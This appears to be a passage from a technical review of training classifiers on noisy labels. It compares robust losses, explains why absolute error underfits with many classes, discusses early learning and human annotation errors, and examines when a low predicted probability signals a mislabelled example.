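Hu and Ma's newer theory uses asymmetric losses, which are defined so that the best prediction for a mixed group always puts all the probability on the most common label. These losses tolerate more kinds of noise than symmetric ones, provided the correct label is the most common one. Hu and Ma assume that every input has exactly one correct label and that the classifier can in principle identify it, so their guarantee does not apply to a mixed group of real wolves and real huskies.

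### Why absolute error barely learns with many classes

At the start of training, p is about 1/c for every example, so the gradient weight under absolute error is 0.09 with ten classes and 0.0099 with a hundred. A robust loss therefore gives even correctly labeled examples almost no weight at first.

A simplified calculation shows how long an example needs to leave this region. Suppose its margin m, the log-odds of the given label, moves independently of all other examples and at a speed equal to the gradient weight. One unit of time is then the time a margin takes to rise by one at a weight of 1. Under cross-entropy the speed is 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^m), so the time to go from m₀ to 0 is the integral of 1 + e^m:

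t = −m₀ + 1 − e^(m₀)

For p = 0.01, m₀ is −4.60, and the example needs 4.60 + 1 − 0.01, or about 5.6 units, to reach p = 0.5. Under absolute error the speed is p(1 − p) = e^m/(1 + e^m)², and the time is the integral of e^(−m) + 2 + e^m:

t = e^(−m₀) − 2m₀ − e^(m₀)

The same change now takes 99 + 9.19 − 0.01, or about 108 units. Most of this comes from the first term, which is close to 1/p, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes, whereas under cross-entropy it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

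| Time from p = 1/c to p = 0.5 | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 8.4 | 39 | 184 |
| Absolute error | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |

In a real network, examples share parameters and help or hinder one another, so these numbers do not give the number of epochs training would take. Going by them, though, training with absolute error should be only slow with ten classes but nearly stop with a thousand.

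Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, give the same explanation in terms of scores. In a freshly initialised network, the scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about one, regardless of the number of classes. But with more classes, the given label needs a higher score to get a noticeable gradient under absolute error. The initial scores overlap well with the range where learning is possible at ten classes, but hardly overlap with it at a thousand. Ou and Zhang calculate an average initial margin of −2.7 for CIFAR-10 and −5.1 for CIFAR-100, which correspond to p of about 0.06 and 0.006. These values of p are slightly below 1/c because the scores vary at random.

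### Underfitting on clean labels

Experiments with correct labels confirm that the loss itself can prevent learning. Ou and Zhang trained the same network with different losses on CIFAR-100 without adding noise. Test accuracy was 71.0% with cross-entropy but only 9.9% with absolute error. The network trained with absolute error had underfitted rather than overfitted, since its accuracy was 10.3% even on the training images, compared with 99.97% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the test accuracies were almost equal, at 93.0% with cross-entropy and 91.9% with absolute error.

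The same network had fitted CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, so it was large enough for the task. Ou and Zhang also estimated that, averaged over the whole of training, updates under absolute error were about 300 times smaller than under cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but only 11 times smaller on CIFAR-10. They then compared two sets of constants for one robust loss. The two sets performed similarly on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy was 59.6% with the constants that gave examples a noticeable weight at the start and 8.7% with those that did not.

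Zhang and Sabuncu had reported the problem five years earlier. In their experiment on clean CIFAR-100, training with absolute error reached a best test accuracy of 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, while training with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after 7 epochs.

The two results for absolute error, 9.9% and 38.3%, come from different set-ups. Ou and Zhang trained for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent and gradually reduced the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) to zero. An example still in the flat region by then could no longer leave it. They also scaled every loss so that its largest gradient weight was 1, which quadruples the weights under absolute error. In the simplified calculation, this shortens the journey from 108 units to 27, still almost five times as long as under cross-entropy.

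Zhang and Sabuncu trained ten times as long and used Adam, a method that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a loss only made all gradients a hundred times smaller, Adam would largely undo the effect. Their result therefore suggests that small gradients are only part of the explanation. Absolute error also weights low-p examples unevenly. At the start, an image at p = 0.02 has about twice the weight of one at p = 0.01, so training concentrates on the labels to which the network already happens to assign higher probability. Zhang and Sabuncu's own explanation is that absolute error does not emphasise difficult examples, which they think makes learning harder when every step uses a random batch.

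Symmetry by itself neither causes nor prevents underfitting. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that dividing any loss by the sum of its values for all labels makes it symmetric, so the theorem also applies to normalised cross-entropy. But when a network was trained on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, normalised cross-entropy gave lower accuracy than plain cross-entropy, which has no such guarantee. Changing the learning rate, its schedule, the number of epochs or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) did not remove the underfitting.

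Normalised cross-entropy fails for a different reason from absolute error. Its updates are large at the start but shrink too early, because the sum it divides by grows as the predictions become more confident. Ou and Zhang measured 29.7% accuracy for it on clean CIFAR-100.

### Mixing losses and warming up

The simplest way to avoid underfitting is to add some cross-entropy to absolute error. If absolute error makes up a share r of the mixture, the weight at very low p is about 1 − r instead of zero. Correctly labeled examples can then leave the flat region of the loss, but wrongly labeled examples also keep affecting the model. In tests by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, such a mixture reached 76.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, close to the 77.3% of cross-entropy. With 40% uniform noise, it reached 48.4%, hardly more than the 47.8% of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, it reached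 87.9%, compared with 69.7% for cross-entropy.

Ma and colleagues instead combine two symmetric losses. The sum is also symmetric, so the theorem still applies. They pair an "active" loss, which only raises the probability of the given label, with a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other labels. They class normalised cross-entropy as active and absolute error as passive. Ou and Zhang object that the distinction depends on how the formula is written, because absolute error can be written either as 1 − p or as a sum over all classes. They attribute the mixture's success to timing, with normalised cross-entropy providing large updates early in training and absolute error taking over later. On clean CIFAR-100, normalised cross-entropy alone reached 29.7% accuracy, absolute error alone reached 9.9%, and the two together reached 68.3%.

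Warm-up also has to last the right length of time, which depends on the network and the data. Zhang and Sabuncu used forty epochs in their main CIFAR-10 experiments but only about ten with a smaller network, whose validation loss levelled off at that point. Too short a warm-up leaves correct labels below the cut-off, and too long a warm-up lets wrong labels rise above it.

### Adjusting the loss to the number of classes

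Ou and Zhang change the weight function itself. Their first method adds a constant to every margin before calculating the weight, and their second multiplies every margin by a constant below one. They choose the constants so that an average example at the start of training gets a substantial weight whatever the number of classes. On clean CIFAR-100, for instance, both methods treat the initial margin of −5.1 as −2, which raises the weight under absolute error from 0.006 to 0.105.

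| Absolute error on CIFAR-100, test accuracy (%) | Clean | 40% uniform | 40% class-dependent | 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Shifted | 68.6 | 50.0 | 39.8 | 47.9 |
| Scaled | 71.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 | 54.7 |

In these runs, the unchanged loss did even worse than the 9.9% from their other experiment. They cite 71.3% for cross-entropy on clean labels, 39.9% with uniform noise and 40.2% with class-dependent noise. On 400 classes from WebVision, a set of web-search photographs with many wrong labels, unchanged absolute error scored 0.25%, the same as random guessing. Cross-entropy scored 70.2% and scaled absolute error 71.9%, though from a single run each.

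These repairs work by suppressing low-p examples less. After the shift for clean CIFAR-100, the weight peaks at p = 0.04 instead of 0.5, so an image at p = 0.05, like the rare dog and the mislabelled cat in the earlier example, gets almost the maximum weight. The shift also reduces the weight at p = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.04, so the network stops pushing correct examples too early. Ou and Zhang suggest this is why scaling, which widens the peak but leaves it at p = 0.5, works better.

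Staats and colleagues add a constant, called a logit bias, to the score of the given label during training. They calculate it from the number of classes alone, so that under absolute error the average p at the start is 0.15. Adding the constant raises the margin by the same amount, so for any loss that depends only on p, the logit bias is equivalent to Ou and Zhang's shift. Both are about 3 for a hundred classes. Staats and colleagues report that absolute error with the bias beats cross-entropy on clean CIFAR-100, but Ou and Zhang's shifted version stayed almost three points behind the figure they cite for cross-entropy.

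Staats and colleagues also found that, with their published settings, none of the robust losses that worked on CIFAR-10 could learn all 1,000 classes of WebVision. With the bias, several of them could, including absolute error and generalized cross-entropy. Another option is to choose a loss's constants so that the initial gradients match those in a setting where the loss is known to work. For example, if p starts at 1/c, generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives a weight of 0.18 with ten classes. To keep that weight, q would have to fall to about 0.37 with a hundred classes and 0.25 with a thousand. Ou and Zhang tuned q on clean CIFAR-100 and settled on 0.3.

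### Robust losses in 2026

Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that a symmetric loss does not have to ignore low-p examples. They make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives the multi-class unhinged loss, which is the average of all scores minus the score of the given label. This loss is linear in the scores, so its gradient with respect to them does not depend on p. Cross-entropy's gradient nearly vanishes on correct examples once the model has fitted them, but the unhinged loss's gradient does not shrink, and under uniform noise the correct examples' gradients outweigh those from wrong labels. Because the loss could fall without limit, they normalise the scores to a fixed length.

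The unhinged loss is also provably the only symmetric loss, up to constants and under mild conditions, that is convex in the scores (bowl-shaped or flat, with no separate local minima). A neural network's loss is still not convex in the network's parameters, so the proof does not guarantee that training finds the minimum. On clean CIFAR-100, the unhinged loss reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy and 16.7% for absolute error. With 40% uniform noise, it reached 59.9%, and a mixture of the unhinged loss and absolute error, called α-MAE, reached 65.9%.

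Hu and Ma's new losses combine two terms. The first raises the probability of the given label and limits the probabilities of the other classes. The second compares the given label with each other class, one at a time. The table compares their CIFAR-100 results for one version, which they call the balanced quadratic function, with results for older losses.

| CIFAR-100 test accuracy (%) | Clean | 40% uniform | 40% class-dependent | 40% instance-dependent | Human errors |
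|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 64.6 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 29.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| Balanced quadratic function | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 64.1 | 59.8 |

By average accuracy, underfitting on CIFAR-100 is thus largely solved, and a loss can now protect against wrong labels without lowering accuracy on clean ones. The averages don't measure whether the network still learns rare classes or difficult images as well as it does with cross-entropy. The advantage is also smaller on some real data. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with labels from the web, cross-entropy reached 68.0%, generalized cross-entropy 69.1%, and the better of Hu and Ma's two losses 70.0%.

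### The training schedule can create or remove robustness

Ou and Zhang measured the average weight that correct and wrong labels received during training on CIFAR-10. Under uniform noise at three rates, correct labels had 3.2 to 3.6 times the weight of wrong ones with absolute error as the loss, and 0.4 to 0.8 times with cross-entropy. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points with absolute error and by 15 to 51 points with cross-entropy. When the wrong labels came from human annotators, correct labels had only 1.3 times the weight of wrong ones with absolute error, and accuracy fell by 10 points.

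These ratios are averages over training, and the balance changes as the network learns the correct labels, because their weight then approaches zero too. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong, and the network has reached p = 0.99 on the correct ones and p = 0.02 on the wrong ones. Under absolute error, each correct label has a weight of 0.0099 and each wrong label 0.0196, so the wrong labels supply 57% of the total. Under cross-entropy they supply more than 98%. A robust loss delays the point at which wrong labels dominate but may not prevent it.

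To test this, Ou and Zhang trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with uniform label noise, a constant learning rate and many more epochs than usual. Networks trained with absolute error eventually fitted the wrong labels, despite the theorem. Ou and Zhang then made plain cross-entropy robust just by raising or lowering its constant learning rate. A higher rate makes the steps more erratic, which they say discourages the network from fitting individual labels. With a lower rate, training ends before the network has fully learned the correct labels, so those labels keep enough weight to counter the wrong ones.

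Lemire Paquin and colleagues found large effects on CIFAR-100 too. Most of their experiments used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually to zero. In another set, they kept the rate constant for 95% of training and then divided it by ten.

| CIFAR-100 test accuracy (%), gradual decay / late drop | Clean | 80% uniform | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 / 75.2 | 14.7 / 21.7 | 45.5 / 49.1 |
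| Generalized cross-entropy | 61.4 / 66.6 | 21.5 / 38.5 | 40.2 / 49.0 |
| Multi-class unhinged loss | 74.7 / 72.5 | 21.0 / 37.1 | 42.6 / 64.8 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 / 71.6 | 29.9 / 37.2 | 42.0 / 65.0 |

With 40% class-dependent noise, cross-entropy beat all three robust losses under gradual decay but trailed two of them by about 16 points under the late drop. A ranking of losses under a single schedule may therefore depend as much on the schedule as on the losses.

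The choice of which epoch to report can have a similar effect. In their main experiments with 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu reported results from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and cross-entropy reached 81.9% while absolute error reached 67.0%. In another experiment with 40% noise, they reported accuracy after the last of 100 epochs, and absolute error reached 74.3% while cross-entropy reached 62.4%. That experiment also used a smaller network without data augmentation, so the reporting rule may not explain the whole reversal. But picking the best epoch favours cross-entropy, which learns quickly and fits the wrong labels later. The validation labels in the main experiments were as noisy as the training labels, so this form of early stopping needs no clean data.

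## Whether wrong labels receive low predicted probability

The argument's second premise is that wrong labels receive a low p. At the start of training p is low for every label, and by the end it can be high for almost every label, so the premise can hold only during the part of training when the network has fitted most of the correct labels but few of the wrong ones.

### Why networks usually fit correct labels first

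Each training step follows the sum of many examples' gradients, and *Coherent Gradients* (2020) explains the order in which examples are learned by how closely these gradients align. The sum of a hundred gradients of equal length is a hundred times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only ten times as long if they are at right angles to one another. Photographs of cats labeled "cat" push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while scattered wrong labels push in many different directions and have a smaller combined effect.

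Suppose a new network cannot yet tell a hundred cat photographs apart and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With 40% uniform noise, sixty photographs are labeled "cat" and about 4.4 have each of the other labels. Under cross-entropy, each example raises the score of its given label by 0.9 and lowers every other score by 0.1. The total change is 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 50 for the cat score and 4.4 × 0.9 − 95.6 × 0.1 = −5.6 for the dog score. The photographs labeled "dog" raise the dog score, but the others lower it more, so the predicted probability of this wrong label falls.

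As long as the network makes similar predictions for all the cat photographs, the p of each wrong label moves towards its frequency of 0.044. To raise p above that, the network has to memorise details that distinguish the mislabelled photograph from the others, which usually takes longer.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) supports this account with measurements showing that the gradients of correctly labelled examples agreed more with one another than those of mislabelled examples did. But *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that this account applies only at the very beginning of training, when the network still misclassifies most examples, and that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences each later step.

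### The evidence from randomly wrong labels

In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu plotted the average predicted probability of correct and wrong labels while a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label noise. Under cross-entropy, the average for wrong labels stayed small at first, then grew quickly as the network began to overfit. Under generalized cross-entropy, it stayed much lower. The assumption that wrong labels receive low probability is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a loss that gives improbable labels little weight helps keep them improbable.

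In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, even though it had only seen them with a wrong label. Later, it predicted the wrong labels instead.

They also proved that this sequence does not require a deep network. Their model is a linear classifier with nearly as many input dimensions as training examples, which come from two overlapping clouds of points. At first, all examples have similar weights in the gradient, and the correct labels determine its direction because they are the majority. As the classifier improves, the wrong labels gain relative weight, and the remaining dimensions are enough to fit them all.

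*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the proof to a small convolutional network with two classes. Each input consists of a signal that reveals the class and a patch of random noise unique to that example. At the end of the first stage of training, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2, and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least log 2. A single threshold at this loss, which corresponds to p = 0.5, therefore separates the two groups perfectly. In the second stage, the network uses the random patches to memorise a substantial fraction of the wrong labels.

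When a larger network was trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped, its agreement with the wrong labels likewise first fell and then rose to 100%. But the proof assumes that label errors are random and that every example of a class contains the same signal. This excludes rare kinds of examples within a class, so real data will rarely separate as cleanly.

Even an imperfect separation can be useful. Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, found clearly different loss distributions for correct and uniformly random labels on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, as long as the learning rate was high. They estimated the loss a random label would have by feeding random inputs into the network's last layer, and used this to set a cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels replaced at random,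 deleting the examples with losses above the cut-off at epoch 75 of 200 raised accuracy from 55.7% to 72.4%.

Early learning also occurs in language models. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching reference answers, some of which are wrong. Early in training, the model's true accuracy improved about equally on problems with correct and wrong references. Later, accuracy on problems with wrong references lagged behind. The paper's proof assumes that the model initially gives the true answer a higher probability than the wrong reference, so it does not cover cases where the wrong reference starts out more probable.

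### The moment at which p is read

Late in training, p no longer distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones. For example, the network that Wang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy eventually reproduced three quarters of the wrong labels. A filter that first uses p at that point would miss most of the errors. The best time to use p depends on unknown properties of the data, so the theory does not give it in advance. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* suggests using the peak of validation accuracy as a guide.

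Reading p too early in training can also mislead. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and gave some of the sums random wrong answers. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones with several optimisers.

Liu and Lu trained on the whole dataset at every step. According to their explanation, each step therefore improves the network's fit to each wrong label more than its fit to each correct one, and this effect repeats at every step. With small batches, each step contains different wrong labels, so the effect weakens or disappears. The task probably matters as well. In modular addition, changing one number by one changes the answer, so similar inputs do not share a label the way photographs of cats do. The networks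 fitted all the training answers long before they could solve new sums, which suggests that they first had to memorise the correct answers too.

They also report the effect on MNIST handwritten digits, but that result looks like chance. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network agreed with 2.86% of the correct labels and 10.87% of the wrong ones after the first epoch. A network that is right on 2.86% of images predicts a wrong digit on the other 97.14%, and a random wrong label matches that digit one time in nine. The network would therefore agree with about 10.8% of the wrong labels without having learned any of them. By the second epoch, it agreed with 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones. This result gives little reason to doubt the early-learning effect in ordinary image classification.

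In the networks trained on modular addition, p late in training was also a poor measure of what a network had learned. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the network solved new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. The original network had therefore learned the rule, although its memorised answers obscured it.

### Wrong labels that the network learns early

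Some wrong labels have a high p even during the period when most do not. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) identified these labels by learning time, the first epoch at which the network has predicted the given label twice in a row. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, so 30,000 labels were correct and 20,000 were wrong. They sorted the mislabelled images by learning time into five groups of 4,000, then trained new networks on all the correctly labelled images plus one of the groups.

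All five training sets had the same noise rate of about 12%, but the set with the earliest-learned errors reduced test accuracy the most. Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much individual training images raised the loss on clean validation images. The average harm was 4.96 for the 4,000 earliest-learned errors and 3.01 for the 4,000 latest-learned ones. A rule that down-weights only low-p examples would therefore leave substantial weight on the most harmful errors.

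Mislabelled images that the network learns early tend to resemble the class in their wrong label. One, labelled "ship", shows an airplane above open sea. In another experiment, with 20% noise, 53.8% of the early-learned errors lay closer to the centre of their wrong class than to that of their true class, compared with 5.4% of the other errors. But these distances are measured in the network's own internal features, and a network that classifies an image as a ship will usually also place it near other ships. A more convincing test used a network first trained only on correctly labelled images. It still learned the earliest-learned errors faster than the others, so their wrong labels were consistent with what the network had learned from correct labels alone.

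To find such errors, Yuan and colleagues return to the early-learned images later in training, around the point where the network begins to overfit. Their Early Cutting step removes an image if it meets three conditions:

- its loss is among the highest 10%, so the network now gives the label a low p;
- the network's highest class probability is among the top 20%, so it firmly predicts another class;
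- the loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

The predicted probability of a wrong label can be high early in training, fall as the network learns better features, and rise again as it memorises the label. The table compares the results of training on a selected 60% of CIFAR-10 with and without this step, when 40% of the labels are wrong. Without it, the method keeps the images that the network learned first. Pair-flip noise always replaces a given class with the same other class.

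| Type of noise | Accuracy without Early Cutting (%) | Accuracy with Early Cutting (%) | Additional images removed | Share of these that were mislabelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 89.39 | 89.66 | 98 | 56 |
| Class-dependent, similar classes | 84.28 | 84.85 | 191 | 95 |
| Pair-flip | 84.71 | 85.88 | 161 | 46 |
| Instance-dependent | 83.12 | 84.31 | 300 | 91 |

With instance-dependent noise, the step recovered 1.2 percentage points by removing only 300 images. But 12% of the labels in the selected set were still wrong, compared with 5% under uniform noise, so most of the errors that passed the first selection also passed the second. The complete method repeats the selection over three rounds and also trains two networks that learn from each other. It reached 90.8% with instance-dependent noise, against 82.8% for plain cross-entropy, but Early Cutting accounts for only part of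 this gain.

### Why uniform noise flatters the premise

Whether the network gives a wrong label a low probability depends on the labels of similar images. In the example with a hundred cats, each wrong label is rare because the forty errors are spread over nine classes. If all forty were labelled "dog", the first training step would raise the dog score as well, by 40 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.1 = 30. The table shows the probabilities that training with cross-entropy moves towards as long as the network cannot tell the photographs apart.

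| Labels in a group of similar cat photographs | p of the correct labels | p of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, spread over nine classes | 0.60 | 0.044 |
| 40% wrong, all "dog" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% wrong, all "dog" | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The third case can occur even when the overall noise rate is low. If 18% of all labels are wrong but all the errors fall on 30% of the images, 60% of the labels on those images are wrong. A robust loss makes this worse because it pushes the predicted probability of the majority label above that label's share of the data. With generalized cross-entropy and q = 0.7, the wrong labels in the third case would reach a p of about 0.79 and the correct ones only 0.21.

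Zhang and Sabuncu's results with class-dependent noise fit the second case. With 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, generalized cross-entropy scored 76.7%, against 80.1% for plain cross-entropy, although it had clearly done better under uniform noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may have given wrong labels a high probability because the confused classes were similar. The truncated version reached 82.3%. Its threshold of 0.5 happens to lie between 0.40 and 0.60, so it may still have separated many of the wrong labels from the correct ones.

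### Errors made by people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared human and synthetic errors. They paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose true labels are known, and called the results CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 image. A majority vote left 9% of the labels wrong, and choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one raised this to 40%. One worker labeled each CIFAR-100 image, and 40% of these labels were wrong.

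Each set of human labels has a synthetic counterpart with the same error rate between every pair of classes, but with the errors falling on random images within each class. Any difference in the results should come from which images people mislabel. The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy was after training on the synthetic labels than on the human labels.

| Accuracy with synthetic errors minus accuracy with human errors | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
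|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 9.00 | 1.20 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.89 | 2.63 | −0.61 |
| Early-learning regularisation | −0.78 | −1.64 | 1.05 |

Co-teaching+ trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other. Early-learning regularisation, from Liu and colleagues, adds a term that pulls each prediction towards the network's own earlier predictions. It did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones on CIFAR-10N, so human errors are not harder for every method. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about p, but Wei, Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the network made a wrong prediction with a probability above 0.95 on its training images. They found that it fitted human errors more readily than synthetic ones.

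The gap for cross-entropy is much smaller on CIFAR-100N, possibly because the synthetic errors there are already plausible, since workers confused most classes with fewer than four others, such as snakes with worms. Some of the "errors" are also defensible. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish is officially labelled "flatfish", but many people would choose "man". There is little reason to expect a low p for a label that correctly describes part of the picture.

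Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, tested more directly whether networks tend to predict the wrong labels that people give. They used one worker's label for each CIFAR-10 image, and about 17% of these labels were wrong. They trained 1,500 networks, each on a different subset of the examples. For each example, they compared how often networks predicted the given label when the example was in their training data and when it was not. A large difference means that the networks had memorised the label.

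More of the human errors than of the synthetic ones had a rate above 0.6 whether or not the example was in the training set. The networks would have predicted these wrong labels anyway, because they had learned the same mistake from other images. Leaving an example out of training before checking its label, as confident learning does, would not expose such an error. Many synthetic errors had a low rate in both cases, so the networks did not learn them even when trained on them.

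Many of the plausible human errors formed tight clusters of similar images. For example, workers had often labelled one cluster of deer "horse", and some of these animals looked more like moose. Lim and colleagues then created synthetic errors in such clusters and compared them with errors near the boundary between classes, previously a common way to imitate human mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with a noise rate of 35%, every method they tested, including generalized cross-entropy, lost between 4.5 and 9.0 percentage points when the errors were clustered.

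The premise that wrong labels receive low p is well supported for scattered errors, such as accidental slips, provided the method measures p after the network has learned the main patterns and before it memorises the exceptions. The premise holds only weakly for consistent confusions between two classes, because a wrong label that is common among similar images gets a fairly high p. It fails when most labels in a group of similar images share the same mistake, and human annotators do make such mistakes.

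## Whether examples with low predicted probability are wrongly labelled

The third premise is that most examples with low predicted probability are wrongly labelled. Whether this is true depends on which correctly labelled examples also get a low probability and how many of them the dataset contains.

### Five kinds of example with a low p

A network may assign low probability to an example's given label for at least five reasons. The table gives an example of each, and a way to produce test cases with known right answers. The perfect annotator in the last column makes no mistakes but sees only the input.

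| Kind | Example | Way to make a test case | What a perfect annotator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | A cat labelled "dog" | Replace a correct label with another one | Changes the label |
| Ambiguous | A blurry photograph of a shirt or T-shirt, labelled "T-shirt" | Collect ten labels per image and pick images on which the annotators split | Keeps the label or records both |
| Rare | A dog of a breed with only five photographs | Remove most images of one class | Keeps the label |
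| Near the boundary | A husky that looks much like a wolf, labelled "husky" | Alter an image slightly towards another class | Keeps the label |
| Belongs to no class | A teapot among cats, chickens and dogs, labelled "chicken" | Mix photographs of objects into a set of handwritten digits | Removes the image |

A perfect annotator would relabel only the mislabelled cat. Ignoring the teapot also does no harm, because the model can learn nothing true from its label. The rare dog and the husky are correctly labelled, so ignoring them does the model some harm. More photographs would make the rare breed easy to recognise, but huskies would still look like wolves however many were added.

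A wrong label is hard to define when a photograph is ambiguous. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, call a label wrong if its true probability for that input is below a chosen threshold. Suppose 99% of the objects that look exactly like the one in a photograph belong to one class and 1% to another. With a threshold of 5%, the second label counts as wrong, even when it correctly names the object. George and colleagues accept this because people who filter a dataset usually want to predict the most common class. They also say the definition may not suit tasks where under-represented cases matter.

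The model's estimate, p, can differ from the true probability in this definition. The rare dog has a true probability of nearly 1 of being a dog, but its p is 0.05. With many similar images, p should be close to the true probability, and a label that differs from all its neighbours is easy to recognise as wrong. George and colleagues point out that when there are only a few similar images, with two different labels among them, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether one label is an error or a useful exception.

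Asking annotators to review their labels can help separate errors from ambiguity. *VariErr NLI* (2024) does this for a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. The annotators explain their labels and later check the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it. If different labels for the same example pass this check, all of them count as legitimate.

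*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared how well 13 difficulty scores, many based on p or the loss, detect different kinds of difficult example after a known share of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 had been altered. The scores detected uniformly random wrong labels and unrelated images much more easily than instance-dependent label errors or atypical images, made by shifting or enlarging the picture. Most of these tests contained one kind of difficulty at a time, so they show whether a score separates difficult images from ordinary ones, not wrong labels from atypical images. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

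Real datasets contain several kinds of label error at once. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a review of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven volunteers worked on it for about two years and found that 5.17% of the pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.84% had a wrong label although one of the categories was right, and 1.49% fitted several categories, including the given one. Another 0.98% remained undecided. Larson and Leach count the first three groups as errors, 10.5% in total, but choosing another category would correct only about a third of them.

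Pages that belong to no category do not always get a low predicted probability. The test set contains 54 copies of a page saying that an image is not available online, and 43 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54.

### The effect of the noise rate

The share of examples with low predicted probability (p) that are wrongly labelled depends heavily on how many wrong labels the dataset contains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cut-off on p flags 80% of mislabelled examples, 50% of hard but correct ones and 1% of easy ones. In a dataset with 500 mislabelled examples, 1,000 hard ones and 8,500 easy ones, the cut-off flags 985 examples, of which 400 (41%) are mislabelled. In a dataset with 4,000 mislabelled examples, 600 hard ones and 5,400 easy ones, it flags 3,554, of which 3,200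 (90%) are mislabelled.

| Flagged examples | Mislabelled | Hard but correct | Easy | Total | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels wrong | 400 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 | 85 of 8,500 | 985 | 41% |
| 40% of labels wrong | 3,200 of 4,000 | 300 of 600 | 54 of 5,400 | 3,554 | 90% |

The cut-off detects wrong labels equally well in both datasets, but the third premise holds only in the second. If the first dataset kept its 1,000 hard examples and some of its easy ones became mislabelled, most of the flagged examples would be mislabelled once 729 labels in the dataset were wrong, a noise rate of about 7%.

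The cut-off removes half of the hard correct examples in both datasets, whether or not the third premise holds. It also barely separates them from mislabelled examples, which it flags at only 1.6 times the rate of hard correct examples, compared with 80 times the rate of easy ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the same relationship as a formula:

θ = πc/f

Here θ is the share of flagged examples that are wrongly labelled, π is the share of all examples that are wrongly labelled, c is the share of wrongly labelled examples that are flagged, and f is the share of all examples that are flagged. For the first dataset, θ = πc/f = 0.05 × 0.80/0.0985 = 0.41. A stricter cut-off reduces both c and f, so it raises θ only if it removes a larger share of the correctly labelled examples from the flagged group than of the wrongly labelled ones.

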